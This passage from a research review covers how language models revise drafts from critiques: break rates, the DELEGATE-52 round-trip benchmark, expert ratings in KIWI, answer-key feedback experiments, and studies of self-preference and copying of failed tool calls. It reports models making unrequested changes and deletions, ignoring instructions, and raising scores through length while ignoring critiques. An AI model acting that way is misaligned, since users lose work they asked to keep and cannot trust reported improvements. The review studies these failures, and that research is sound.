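Rewording is not penalized as long as the judge still finds the content. The researchers also calculate an overall coverage score as the weighted average Σwᵢsᵢ / Σwᵢ, where wᵢ is the importance of a requirement. If a revision adds one missing item and drops another of equal weight, coverage stays the same and only the break rate reflects the loss.

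The break rate, however, counts every requirement equally, regardless of weight. For example, a report might fully meet four requirements, one with a weight of 3 and three with a weight of 1. Coverage falls from 100% to 50% if a revision no longer meets the requirement with a weight of 3, but only to 83% if it no longer meets one of the others. The break rate is 25% in both cases.

The break rate only covers requirements on the checklist. A revision could delete a useful table or insert a false statement, and the rate would stay at zero if no requirement concerned either. Chen and colleagues also say that their method doesn't penalise length, and that one agent had high coverage partly because its reports were about twice as long as the others'. An agent that only added text would break very little, even if the report became tiresome to read.

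Separate measures of factual support fill some of this gap. A model extracts the claims from a report and checks each against the web pages that the report cites for it. Citation faithfulness is the number of supported claims divided by the number of claims with a citation. Claim groundedness divides the same number by all claims. Both are calculated over a whole report, so neither changes if a revision replaces ten well-supported claims with ten other well-supported claims. Tracking individual claims from draft to revision would catch the change.

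### Edits that should cancel out

Another approach is to ask a model for an edit and then for its reverse, which should leave the document unchanged. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) does this with DELEGATE-52, a benchmark built from real documents in 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. In one task, a model splits a charity's ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. Then, with no memory of the split, the model merges the files into one ledger in date order. The score is sim(s, ŝ), the similarity between the original s and the reconstruction ŝ, on a scale from 0 to 1. A perfect model scores 1, and any loss of content is collateral change. Researchers don't have to write a reference answer, and they can chain many round trips to see whether damage builds up.

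The similarity measure has to ignore harmless differences and notice serious ones. For each field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its meaningful parts. A recipe becomes a list of ingredients with quantities and units, a list of steps and a list of tips, and then

similarity = 0.4 × ingredients + 0.4 × steps + 0.2 × tips

Reordering the ingredients or writing 200 g of butter as 0.2 kg does not affect the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g does, even though only one character differs. The researchers tuned the score's parts and weights by removing content from documents and checking that scores fell in proportion.

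They also split the lost points into deletion and corruption. For a document with n parts and a reconstruction with m,

deletion = 1 − min(m/n, 1)

corruption = min(m/n, 1) − similarity

If a document has 20 entries, its reconstruction has 18 and the similarity is 0.75, the loss of 0.25 is split into 0.10 from deletion and 0.15 from corruption. The split is based on the number of entries, so if a model drops a real entry and invents another, the whole loss counts as corruption.

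Writing 52 programs is a lot of work, so the researchers tested whether a general-purpose measure could replace them. They compared eight such measures with their own scores on 9,851 reconstructions. The measures included Levenshtein similarity, measures based on language-model representations of the text, and two model judges. A GPT 5.4 judge did best, with a rank correlation of 0.63. But many of these cases were easy because the reconstruction was obviously too short or too long. Among the roughly 4,600 reconstructions within 20% of the original length, the judge's correlation fell to 0.47, or about 22% of the variance.

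The paper's claim that generic measures capture at most 25% of the variance applies to these harder cases. On the full sample, the judge's figure would be about 40%. Word-overlap and character measures lowered scores for harmless changes, while the judges and representation-based measures gave high scores to documents that looked right but contained serious mistakes.

This comparison treats the purpose-built scores as correct. If one of the 52 programs does not measure some aspect of a document, a judge that accounts for it would be scored as less accurate even though it was right. The tests with removed content make large errors of this kind unlikely, but Laban and colleagues accept that some gaps probably remain.

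A round-trip score can't show which of the two steps caused an error, and a badly done first step may be easier to undo. A GPT 5.4 judge reviewed 12,409 steps and found that models attempted at least part of the instruction in 93.8% of them, but only part of it in 16.7%, so the scores are probably somewhat too high. The method also excludes many changes that critics commonly ask for. "Cut the last sentence" can't be reversed unless the model keeps a copy of the sentence, and "make this livelier" has no single inverse. DELEGATE-52 therefore measures how well models preserve documents when following exact instructions, a task related to revising from a critique but not the same.

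### Scoring the trial summary by hand

The trial summary is short enough to score completely. The draft got four facts right: 200 patients took part, the drug reduced relapse, the rate fell from 40% to 30%, and side effects were mild. These are the checklist for the break rate. Excess distance also needs a reference repair, and a cautious editor might write:

A trial of 200 patients with 12 months of follow-up found that the drug reduced relapse from 40% to 30%. Side effects were mild.

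This inserts five words, replaces one and deletes the ten words of the last sentence, for an edit distance of 16. Dividing that by the draft's 34 words gives 0.47. The counts below ignore capitals and punctuation and treat hyphenated terms as single words.

| Version | Valid points met | Accepts "2,000 patients" | Break rate | Words edited | Normalised distance | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
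| Unchanged draft | 0 of 3 | No | 0% | 0 | 0.00 | −0.47 |
| Cosmetic edit | 0 of 3 | No | 0% | 15 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
| Claimed fix | 2 of 3 | No | 0% | 15 | 0.44 | −0.03 |
| Partial correction | 1 of 3 | No | 0% | 6 | 0.15 | −0.32 |
| Sound revision | 3 of 3 | No | 0% | 20 | 0.59 | 0.12 |
| Mistaken point obeyed | 3 of 3 | Yes | 25% | 21 | 0.62 | 0.15 |
| Over-editing | 3 of 3 | No | 0% | 35 | 0.90 | 0.43 |
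| Regression | 3 of 3 | No | 25% | 23 | 0.68 | 0.21 |

The table counts the sound revision as meeting the point about the false figure because it drops that figure and gives the two rates, although it never writes "10 percentage points" or "25%". A scorer who required the critic's exact wording would give two out of three to this revision, to the regression, and to the version that applies the mistaken point.

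Distance alone does not distinguish these versions well. The sound revision edits 20 words, the version with the false number of patients edits 21, and the version without the safety finding edits 23. The over-edited version has by far the largest distance but contains no errors. If RARR's preservation formula were applied to words instead of characters, and raters found the intent preserved, the unchanged draft would score 1, the sound revision 0.41 and the over-edited version 0.

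The break rate identifies both damaging revisions, but only because the checklist happens to include the facts they lost. Excess distance is useful only for revisions that made the requested fixes, as the negative values in the last column show. The cosmetic edit fixes nothing but still scores better than the sound revision.

Excess also depends on which repair is used as the reference, and a passage of prose can usually be repaired in more than one way. "A 12-month trial of 200 patients" would add the length of follow-up with one new word instead of five, and using it as the reference would raise every excess in the table by 0.12. The sound revision's excess comes from merging the first two sentences, which most readers would probably consider an improvement.

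### What the critique allows

All of these metrics need a way to decide which changes the critique justified, including changes that follow from it, such as correcting the same figure elsewhere in the text. A model that corrects only the flagged figure leaves a text that contradicts itself, yet its revision has a smaller distance from the original than one that corrects every instance. If the reference repair also corrects only the flagged figure, the metric would count the other corrections as unnecessary edits.

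In the planted-bug experiments, the researchers know which changes are allowed because they planted the bugs. In DELEGATE-52, the pair of instructions determines which changes are allowed. Gao and colleagues leave part of the decision to raters, who judge whether the revision preserved the intent. Chen and colleagues treat everything the draft did well as protected, which makes sense when the feedback asks for a new topic or a different layout. This would work less well if a user asked for a report half as long, because many of the changes counted as breaks would be cuts the user wanted.

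Critiques in everyday use don't come with a list of the changes they permit, so someone has to write one before scoring. For the trial summary, the list could allow adding the follow-up time and changing or removing the words "a 10% reduction", require deleting the last sentence, and rule out all other changes. The false comment permits no changes. Merging two sentences and dropping the safety finding are both unpermitted under this list, so the scorer still has to decide which of them did any harm.

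The list is also harder to write when the comment is vague. "Tighten this up" permits cuts but doesn't specify where, so two careful scorers could disagree about whether the sentence on side effects could be cut.

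## Early expert ratings of model revisions, 2022 to 2024

Before researchers had lists of protected content or drafts whose smallest repair was known, they mostly asked people to read the draft, the critique and the revision side by side. Between 2022 and 2024, these readers included the researchers themselves, paid annotators and subject specialists. The models that wrote the revisions, from GPT-3 to GPT-4, are now several generations old, so their success rates are weak evidence about current models. But the readers' comments describe many of the failures that researchers later tried to count in experiments.

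### Deleting words and correcting summaries

In 2022 it wasn't obvious that a language model could use a critique at all. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2022) first tested this on a task simple enough for a program to score. Models received sentences containing up to ten insults and the words "nice person", and had to remove one to three named insults and change nothing else. An output counted only if it matched the target exactly. The largest version of GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), succeeded 38.5% of the time. The next largest succeeded 8.7% of the time, and the two smallest about 1%.

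The researchers concluded that only large models incorporate feedback accurately, although even the best one failed on most sentences. Exact matching gives zero both to a model that leaves the named insult in place and to one that removes a neighbouring word along with it, so the score doesn't distinguish the two failures.

The researchers then studied summaries of 100 Reddit posts. Two of them wrote critiques, and the model produced 20 revisions for each. An embedding model, which converts texts into lists of numbers so that similar meanings get similar numbers, picked the revision closest in meaning to the critique. One of the researchers judged that 72% of the selected revisions incorporated at least one point from the critique, compared with 15% of revisions written without it.

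Requiring a revision to address at least one point in the critique is a lenient standard. In one case, the critique listed several details for the summary to mention, including that a couple had been together for seven months, that the woman was frustrated and that she thought she was in love. One revision added only the frustration, which would be enough to pass. The model also had a limit of 48 tokens, or roughly 35 words, so some critiques probably listed more than would fit.

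A year later, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) repeated the work with hired annotators and a stricter question.

| | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Posts | 100 | 500 |
| Who wrote the critiques | Two of the researchers | Hired annotators |
| Who rated the revisions | One of the researchers | Crowd workers |
| What counted as success | At least one point incorporated | Most important point incorporated |
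| Revisions to select from | 20 | 5 |
| Success with critique and selection | 72.0% | 57.4% |
| Success without critique | 15.0% | 30.8% |

The benefit fell from 57 percentage points to 27. Several things changed at once, so no single cause explains the drop. The later figures are more trustworthy because the raters were independent, and they also separate the effect of the critique from the effect of selection. A revision picked at random from the five addressed the main point 49.6% of the time, so the critique added about 19 points and selection another 8.

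Annotators who wrote summaries from scratch addressed the main point 74.0% of the time without receiving the critique. This rate is less surprising given that the same annotator wrote both the critique and the summary for each post.

The 2022 method of selecting the revision most similar to the critique did not work in 2023, when readers preferred that revision to a random one only 48.3% of the time. Asking the model which revision best incorporated the critique raised this to 56.0%, and taking the longest revision raised it to 65.0%. About 77% of the critiques concerned missing information, which a longer summary is more likely to contain.

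In 2022, readers ranked five versions of a summary, including a draft and a revision written with the critique. The revision beat the draft 83.0% of the time when the draft ranked fourth, but only 7.8% of the time when it ranked second. The ranking itself produces most of this difference. A second-place draft loses to one of the other four versions, so their average success rate against it is 25%. A fourth-place draft loses to three of them, which makes the average 75%. Since 7.8% is still well below 25%, some harm to good drafts is plausible, but much less than the raw figures suggest.

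### When the critique made a difference

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI trained models of five sizes to answer questions about a text, criticise the answers and revise them. Each model revised its original answers twice, once using its own critique and once with only a request to improve them. Human labellers compared both revisions with the original answers.

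Revision did not help the small models much, with or without a critique. The large models improved their answers both ways, but the critique seemed to add something only when the model wrote several critiques and used the one it rated most helpful. Writing eight revisions without a critique and keeping the best may have worked even better, though the results were noisy. Better critiques led to better revisions, but this is only indirect evidence that the models followed the critiques, because the labellers chose the better answer overall and did not record whether a revision did what its critique asked.

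One study measured how often human readers miss flaws. Labellers working alone found a flaw in 54% of a model's answers, but in 78% when they could also see critiques written by a model. People also wrote answers with a deliberately well-hidden flaw, which labellers found 27% of the time on their own and 45% with help. Someone rating a revision has the same difficulty, because it is fairly easy to see whether a requested change is there but much harder to notice that a sentence elsewhere has become false. Early ratings therefore probably undercount regressions.

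*Constitutional AI* (2022), from the AI company Anthropic, describes a case in which the critique hardly mattered. A model criticised its own harmful answers and then rewrote them. The researchers read samples from a 52-billion-parameter model and found that the critiques were sometimes reasonable but often inaccurate or overstated. The revisions were still generally less harmful than the drafts.

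Writing a critique first made small models' revisions less harmful, but it made no noticeable difference for large models. The large models could apparently produce a less harmful answer whatever the critique contained, so an improved revision is poor evidence that the critique was right. The observation about inaccurate critiques came from reading samples, without a published count, and the harmlessness scores came from a model trained to predict human preferences.

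### Bad critiques and good critiques badly applied

A revision can fail because the critique was bad or because the model applied a good critique badly. *Self-Refine* (2023), which describes a method where one model drafts, criticises and revises in a loop, separates these causes in an error analysis of chat replies. In the sample, 25% of the critiques were incorrect and another 30% were too generic to be useful. When revising, the model sometimes ignored good critiques, but it was robust to incorrect or generic ones 60% of the time.

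The 60% alone doesn't show that the model judges critiques well, because a model that ignored every critique would score 100%. Researchers need to know both how often the same model follows correct critiques and how often it resists wrong ones.

*Self-Contrast* (2024) reports a similar manual check on school mathematics problems. Among answers that were wrong both before and after revision, the critique was confidently wrong in 53.5% of cases and changed from one attempt to the next in 45.3%. Only about 1% of cases remain, so the models hardly ever received a correct critique, and these failures provide almost no evidence about whether models ignore correct critiques.

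Scores could also rise while the model ignored its critiques. *SELF-[IN]CORRECT* (2024) re-examined a Self-Refine task in which the model had to write a sentence containing certain keywords. The model tended to extend its sentence each round, often ignoring the latest critique and sometimes adding no new keywords, yet its score kept rising. Together with the success of the longest summaries in 2023, this suggests that some of the early gains came from length.

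### Researchers instructing three models

*KIWI* (Xu, Lo and colleagues, 2024) is the most detailed study of the period. It used 78 questions about research on language technology, each paired with about six papers that contained the material for an answer. A model drafted an answer, and an expert told it what to change. The expert then rated the revision as good, neutral (the model had partly followed the instruction) or bad, and explained why. This continued until the expert was satisfied or had given ten instructions. The 15 experts all had at least a year of research experience in the field and did not know which model they were using. They completed 234 sessions with a total of 1,260 turns (each turn is one instruction and the resulting revision).

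The experts rated 59% of GPT-4's revisions as good, compared with 27% for Llama 2, an open model from Meta. GPT-3.5 came in between. Success depended heavily on the kind of instruction:

| Instruction | Share of all instructions | GPT-4 rated good | GPT-3.5 rated good | Llama 2 rated good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add related information | 43% | 57% | 45% | 34% |
| Cover the question more fully | 9% | 40% | 31% | 12% |
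| Clarify a concept | 5% | 52% | 50% | 50% |
| Remove something | 13% | 77% | 28% | 16% |
| Shorten | 10% | 63% | 27% | 23% |
| Reorganise | 11% | 74% | 27% | 34% |

Another 6% of instructions asked for a specific edit, such as adding a sentence the expert supplied word for word. All three models did poorly on these, although a person could make such an edit in seconds.

GPT-4's weakest result in the table was on requests to cover the question more fully, which usually meant combining several papers and fitting the new material into the existing text. For each request for information, a search tool first looked for relevant passages in the papers. Xu and colleagues examined 20 failed requests and found that the tool had supplied enough material for 10, only some of it for four, and nothing relevant for six. No reviser could have met those six requests using the passages it had.

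The experts' comments are the most useful part of the study. GPT-4 sorted the comments on the 760 neutral or bad revisions into categories, after agreeing with human labels on 90% of a small test sample:

- In 31% of cases, the model made changes that nobody had requested. One expert asked for at most three sentences on the pros and cons of each method. The model shortened those paragraphs but also added a new one and removed other information.
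- In 21%, the model did not make the requested change. One expert asked for less discussion of a topic and found that nothing seemed to have gone.
- In 11%, the model broke a condition such as length or position. For example, it supplied a definition but did not put it in the first sentence as asked.
- In 9%, the new material fitted badly and made the answer less coherent.
- The remaining 28% had other faults.

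Experts therefore complained of unrequested changes in about 19% of all turns (0.31 × 760 / 1,260) and of ignored instructions in about 13%. The true rates are probably higher, because each failed revision went into only one category and the experts did not have to check facts, so a revision rated good could still contain a new error.

The comments describe what went wrong but not why. The prompt for each revision told the model to preserve all relevant information from the previous answer, but the model still made deletions that no one had requested. The same instruction, which the experts had not written, conflicted with their requests to shorten or remove material. This may explain why the model did not make some of those cuts.

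The overall success rates are even harder to interpret. Each expert's next instruction depended on the model's last answer, so the three models did not receive the same requests. A model that kept making the same mistake could also receive several bad ratings for it. Sessions averaged 6.3 turns with Llama 2 and 4.7 with GPT-4. Experts could reduce this effect by correcting an answer by hand, which they did in 315 turns.

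### Judging whether the instruction was followed

Xu and colleagues also had GPT-4 judge 186 of the revisions, most of which came from the other two models. It had to decide whether each revision was good, with neutral and bad combined into one category. Its accuracy was 63% with instructions alone and 68% when it also saw ten rated examples. When people re-rated a separate sample of 65 revisions, they matched the original expert 80% of the time. (The paper's text puts GPT-4 without examples slightly below a rule that always answers "bad", but its table gives that rule only 53%.)

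Given instructions but no examples, GPT-4 approved 75% of the revisions, while the experts had approved just under half. Kappa, calculated from the reported figures, is about 0.28 for GPT-4 without examples, 0.35 with them, and 0.59 for the human readers. The human readers were also more lenient than the original experts. The expert who gave the instruction had rejected 37% of the revisions the readers approved, and presumably had a clearer idea of what the instruction meant.

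Lenient judging may also explain the near-perfect revision scores in a study from the previous year. *Data-Efficient Alignment of Large Language Models with Human Feedback Through Natural Language* (Jin, Mehri and colleagues, 2023) used ChatGPT to score how well three models followed critiques of 551 flawed answers. Average scores ranged from 4.85 to 4.99 out of 5. When the models revised answers using vague critiques and ChatGPT scored the revisions against detailed critiques the models had never seen, the averages were still 4.77 to 4.94. Either the faults were so obvious that a vague critique was enough, or ChatGPT gave high scores to almost everything.

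### What later work confirmed and overtook

Smaller models can now use critiques, though earlier work found that only very large ones could. The smaller reviser that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested, with 8 billion parameters, used feedback to fix many planted errors that it missed without it. In 2022, a GPT-3 model of similar size could rarely delete the right word from a sentence. The tasks differ, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it.

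Later work supports the early evidence that models are often worse at finding faults than at fixing them. In *RefineBench* (2025), Llama 3.1 with 70 billion parameters passed 4.7% of tasks at first and 4.6% after several rounds of unaided revision. When told what to fix, it reached 69.7%. Giving Llama and Gemini 2.5 Pro the full list of grading criteria also raised each model's final result by more than 40 percentage points.

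Unrequested changes were the most common complaint in 2024, and the high break rates that Chen and colleagues measured in 2026 show that newer models still make them. Model judges have improved since GPT-4, but their judgments still agree poorly with people's on real complaints. Models also still ignore instructions. In *RefineBench*, about 30% of the Llama model's answers still failed after repeated guidance on what to fix.

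## Correct critiques that leave the error in place: experiments with answer keys

In the early studies, it was often unclear whether an error survived because the critique was wrong or because the reviser made poor use of a correct one. Giving the critic an answer key removes most of this doubt. The critic sees the correct answer, and often a worked solution, and explains where the draft went wrong. The reviser sees only the explanation and tries again, and the researchers check its new answer against the key. If the error persists, they can read the critique to see whether it was sound.

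### Ten rounds of hints

*FEEDBACK FRICTION* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used this design on nine tasks. Two are sets of math problems (AIME 2024, from a school competition, and MATH-500), two are sets of trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), three are multiple-choice exams (MMLU, the harder MMLU Pro, and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science), and two are five-digit multiplication, in base 10 and base 16. The models were Meta's Llama 3.3, Llama 4 Scout and Llama 4 Maverick, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 with and without extended thinking. These models date from around early 2025, and newer ones have long since surpassed them.

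A model that answered wrongly received feedback and tried again, for up to ten rounds, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in view. There were three grades of feedback:

- The weakest told the model only that its answer was incorrect.
- For the middle grade, the same model acted as critic. It saw the correct answer and any available worked solution, and explained the mistake.
- For the strongest, GPT-4.1 mini wrote the explanation from the same material. It was probably less capable than Claude 3.7, but it had the key.

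The critic had instructions not to reveal the answer, and a filter replaced any answer it gave anyway with a placeholder. The filter hid the letter of the correct option in multiple-choice questions and every accepted form of the answer in TriviaQA. In multiplication it also hid the partial products, which the model could otherwise have simply added up. Without this masking, a model could have copied the answer and scored perfectly without understanding the critique. Even after a perfect critique, the model therefore still has to work out the final answer itself.

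Explanations improved accuracy substantially. Llama 4 Maverick scored 46.7% on AIME when told only that its answers were wrong, and 73.3% with the strongest feedback. The same change in feedback raised its GPQA score from 85.9% to 96.5%. Both conditions had the same number of rounds, so the gain came from the content of the critiques, not from extra attempts.

Even so, every model levelled off below what Jiang and colleagues call its target accuracy, the score it would reach if it made full use of all the feedback. The target is below 100% when faulty critiques or unclear questions explain some of the remaining errors, since a model can't be expected to correct those. If a model ends at 80% and a quarter of its remaining errors are of this kind, its target is 95%, and it has fallen 15 points short.

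The best models fell 15 to 25 points short on AIME and 3 to 8 points short on GPQA. These gaps amount to few questions, about five to seven of the 30 problems on AIME 2024 and between 6 and 16 of the 198 questions on GPQA.

### Sorting the errors that remained

To find out why errors persisted, the researchers had another model, o4-mini, read the record of each problem Claude 3.7 had failed to solve and assign a cause to the failure.

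| Task | Extended thinking | Resistance to feedback | Faulty feedback | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro | No | 64.6% | 28.0% | 7.4% |
| MMLU Pro | Yes | 62.8% | 30.8% | 6.4% |
| GPQA | No | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| GPQA | Yes | 85.7% | 14.3% | 0% |
| TriviaQA | No | 72.4% | 25.0% | 2.6% |
| TriviaQA | Yes | 71.7% | 28.3% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | No | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | Yes | 100% | 0% | 0% |

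Two people independently labelled samples of the errors and agreed with o4-mini 96% of the time, compared with 78% for GPT-4.1 mini. (The plan was to sample 50 errors per task, which AIME can hardly have supplied.)

The table shows that a critic can have the answer key and still write a bad critique. On MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, o4-mini attributed a quarter or more of the failures to the feedback. In one law question, a homeowner misses two premium payments before her house burns down. According to the key, the insurer had an independent duty to pay. The critic had seen the key but told the model that the insurer's duty depended on the premiums, which pointed the model away from the right option.

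The resistance label is harder to trust. o4-mini's instructions included a category for problems beyond the tested model's ability, with a difficult mathematics problem as the example, but o4-mini attributed every AIME failure to resistance. Its high agreement with the human annotators shows that they applied the categories in the same way, but doesn't establish that a model resisted the hints when it failed a competition problem after several of them.

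One of the paper's examples of resistance is also doubtful because the answer key may be wrong. An MMLU question asks which crop began the Third Agricultural Revolution, also known as the Green Revolution. Llama 4 Scout chose wheat, and the critic told it to look for the cereal that breeders had targeted first. The model chose wheat again, citing the plant breeder Norman Borlaug. Histories commonly trace the Green Revolution to Borlaug's wheat in Mexico, so the model may well have been right. The critique also gave no evidence against wheat.

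### Resistance or inability?

Any current model can carry out an instruction such as "cut the last sentence", so if the sentence is still there after the revision, the model has ignored the critique. A critique such as "your boundary should be an oblique line" is a hint, and a model can accept it, try to use it and still get the wrong answer. Jiang and colleagues count both failures as resistance, although their prompt only asked the model to answer the question again.

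Their own geometry example looks more like inability, since the model took up the critic's idea but could not do the geometry. The problem asks for the probability that a random point in a rectangle lies closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is 1/2, because each quarter of the rectangle has a diagonal from the centre to a corner, and the perpendicular bisector of that diagonal cuts the quarter in half. Llama 4 Scout assumed that the region was a smaller rectangle and answered 1/4. After the critic explained that the boundaries were oblique, the model said it had changed its understanding and referred to the right lines, but it wrongly concluded that they enclosed a square and answered 1/4 again.

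The multiple-choice tests offer better evidence of real resistance to feedback. GPQA questions have four options, so a model that never repeats a rejected answer must be right by its fourth attempt, even by guessing. A model that is still wrong after ten rounds has repeated answers it had already been told were wrong. When Llama 4 Maverick was told only that its answer was incorrect, it still missed about 14% of GPQA questions. Except on questions with a wrong key, where repeating an answer may be reasonable, it failed to use the simplest information in the feedback. The argument doesn't apply to AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999 and ruling out ten of them hardly helps.

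Another analysis in the paper gives some indication of how much inability contributes. The researchers had Llama 3.3 answer each question 100 times without feedback, then grouped the questions by how often it was right. The table below covers the questions it got right at most about 10% of the time. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, shows these questions' share of all the errors that remained after feedback.

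| Task | Hard questions | Right on first attempt | Right after feedback | Share of remaining errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 58 | 3.4% | 81.0% | 61% |
| MMLU Pro | 257 | 8.6% | 69.6% | 76% |
| TriviaQA | 122 | 4.1% | 75.4% | 86% |
| Five-digit multiplication | 360 | 5.0% | 73.1% | 90% |

Feedback corrected most of the answers that the model almost never got right alone, which is hard to reconcile with a general unwillingness to accept correction. The remaining errors were concentrated on those same questions. This could happen if the model lacked the knowledge to finish from a hint or if it held a firm but wrong belief, and accuracy alone can't distinguish between the two.

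Four further comparisons would help to separate the two explanations:

1. Reveal the solution one step at a time. A model that lacks ability should succeed once enough steps are in place, while a resistant one should keep its old answer even when the critique contains the correct one.
2. Give the same hints to a copy of the model that has not seen the failed attempt. If it does better, the old answer is getting in the way.
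3. Check whether the intermediate steps change. A model that follows the critique into a new mistake differs from one that repeats its original argument.
4. Supply the finished correction and ask the model only to apply it.

Existing results on explicit requests suggest that inability is a large part of the problem. In *RefineBench*, the best models come close to full marks when the feedback states each unmet requirement.

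### Confidence and other possible causes

The researchers' account of confidence changed between versions of the paper. The first preprint measured it as the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to the *T* tokens of its answer:

confidence = exp( (1/T) × Σ log p(token) )

This measure did not correlate significantly with final accuracy on five-digit multiplication. The published version uses semantic entropy instead. The model answers the same question many times, a program groups answers with the same meaning, and the entropy is −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. If all the answers mean the same thing, the entropy is 0, and if they split evenly between two meanings, it is log 2, or about 0.69. Jiang and colleagues found that answers were more resistant to correction when the model was confident, meaning when the entropy was low.

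Both results can be true. Token probabilities depend partly on wording, so a model can spread probability across several phrasings of an answer it would give every time. But the later result is still a correlation. A model may return to the same wrong answer because it keeps that answer even when it could produce another, or because its knowledge leads to no other answer.

The preprint reports little support for other explanations. Questions about well-known subjects, judged by visits to their Wikipedia pages, were no more resistant to correction than questions about obscure ones. Longer calculations weren't consistently harder to correct either, since Llama 4 Scout improved more on six-digit multiplication than on five-digit. The three Llama models mostly failed on different questions. All three missed only two of the 29 GPQA questions that at least one of them missed. The overlap would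 be small anyway if one model made few errors, so it is weak evidence against the idea that some questions are too hard.

Attempts to stop the models from repeating their old answers helped only partly. The researchers raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more random, by 0.15 each round. This made the answers more varied but hardly more accurate. They then also had the model write 25 answers per round, discarded any it had already given and picked one of the rest at random. Scores rose on both multiple-choice and open questions but stayed below the targets. On multiple-choice questions, this procedure works partly by elimination, so the gain there doesn't mean that the models used the critique better.

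### Offering the finished correction

Guey and Bougault (2026), in *Self-Preference Is Weak or Absent in Verifiable Instruction-Following Revision*, tested whether models, which sometimes overrate their own text as judges, also reject valid corrections to it. They gave the model a finished edit and asked whether to accept it, so an inability to write the fix could not explain a rejection.

The drafts answered prompts from IFEval, a set of writing tasks with requirements that a program can check, such as using only capital letters or including a certain word. The researchers kept drafts that broke at least one requirement. For each draft, they generated small edits and kept one that, according to the checking program, met a broken requirement without breaking another. The model that had written the draft then accepted or rejected the edit within its original conversation. A model from a different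 family made the same decision in a new conversation that presented the text only as a draft response. Each model made the decision three times.

| Author of the draft | Drafts | Author rejected the fix | Other model rejected it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 34 | 13.7% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 19 | 17.5% | 15.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 19 | 15.8% | 29.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13 | 15.4% | 43.6% |
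| All | 85 | 15.3% | 20.4% |

Authors rejected slightly fewer fixes than outsiders did, a difference of 5.1 points (95% confidence interval: 12.9 points fewer to 2.7 points more). Taken at face value, this rules out any strong tendency to defend one's own draft. But the authors' rates hardly vary between families, while the outsiders' rates range from 9% to 44%, so the comparison depends heavily on how strict the outside models were. Having every other family judge every draft would have fixed this problem.

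The models rejected roughly one verified fix in six, sometimes with good reason. GPT-4o mini classified 38 of their 39 stated reasons as concerning a flaw in the edit. In one case, the edit inserted a required name into a limerick but spoiled its rhyme scheme. The checking program tests only the listed requirements, so it can pass an edit that a good editor would refuse. In an early pilot that offered several near-identical fixes for each draft, models accepted only 44%, and about half of the rejections were for redundancy.

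The edits in these experiments were small and checkable. Guey and Bougault used mid-tier models because stronger ones make too few mistakes on IFEval. Accepting a correction is easier than writing one, and a model might be less likely to revise an argument or a style than its punctuation.

### When the failed attempt invites a repeat

Even if it makes little difference who wrote the old attempt, its text may still affect the revision, because a reviser usually has the draft in front of it and language models tend to copy text they have just seen. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, measured this tendency in small agents that call software tools. When a call fails, the surrounding program normally adds the call and its error message to the conversation and asks the model to continue. The error message serves as the critique, and the model's next call is the revision.

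Gumaan compared the probability that a model would write the failed call before the attempt and after the failure:

gain = log P(failed call | before) − log P(failed call | after)

A useful error message should make the gain positive, but the gain was negative for all six models tested (135 million to 1.7 billion parameters). On average, recording the failure multiplied the odds of each token in the failed call by about 2.8. When the models chose among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When they always chose the most likely next token, they repeated the failed call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with 0% before the failure.

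That 19% is an average over six models whose results varied widely. The three SmolLM2 models repeated the call in 27% to 43% of cases, a Qwen2.5 model did so in 3%, and the other two never did. The probability of a repeat rose in all six, but in three of them a repeat rarely or never became the most likely output.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call. The rise in log-probability then splits into two parts:

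−gain = effect of seeing the call + effect of learning that it failed

Of the total effect of 23.9 for the smallest model, 21.7 came from seeing the call and 2.2 from learning that it had failed. Across the six models, seeing the call accounted for 83% of the effect. In a second test, models repaired Python programs. Error messages pushed them slightly away from the faulty code, but the tendency to copy it was far stronger. A more detailed error message with a hint at the correction made no measurable difference, while quoting the failed call again in the message made the models more likely to repeat it.

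Gumaan then let one model, the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, attempt 24 tasks under several arrangements.

| What the model saw after a failure | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| The call and its error message | 31% | 42% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat failed calls | 24% | 58% |
| A short description of the failure instead of the call | 16% | 33% |
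| Nothing, with the failed attempt deleted | 80% | 33% |
| The call and message, with exact repeats blocked | 8% | 42% |
| A short description, with exact repeats blocked | 7% | 33% |

Deleting the failure made repetition much worse because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake and, with no randomness, the model made the same mistake again. Blocking exact repeats reduced repetition the most but solved no additional tasks. In one task, the blocked model kept the same faulty call and attached pieces of the error message to it. Only the plain instruction raised the number of tasks solved, although its effect on repetition was too uncertain to count as a reduction. The success rates are all imprecise because they come from 24 tasks and one model.

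Copying could contribute to the failures that Jiang and colleagues saw, since their models also had every wrong answer in view. It could also help explain why some of the coding models that Yen and colleagues tested resubmitted identical programs. But those models are far larger than Gumaan's, and the effect weakened with size within each family that Gumaan tested. If a line fitted through Gumaan's six models held, the effect would disappear at about 38 billion parameters, but leaving out one model at a time moves that point to between 20 and 79 billion, so Gumaan is right not to treat it as a forecast.

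The remedies don't transfer easily to prose either. An agent can replace a failed call with a one-line description, but a model revising an essay needs the essay itself and should keep most of what it copies from the draft.

### Corrections that models accept and then forget

A model can also accept a correction and later stop applying it. *RefuteBench* (Yan, Luo and Zhang, 2024) tested this in seven models, including GPT-4, Claude 2 and ChatGPT, on question answering, translation and email writing. The user corrected the model's first response, and the researchers checked whether the model agreed. They then repeated the original request, either immediately or after three unrelated exchanges.

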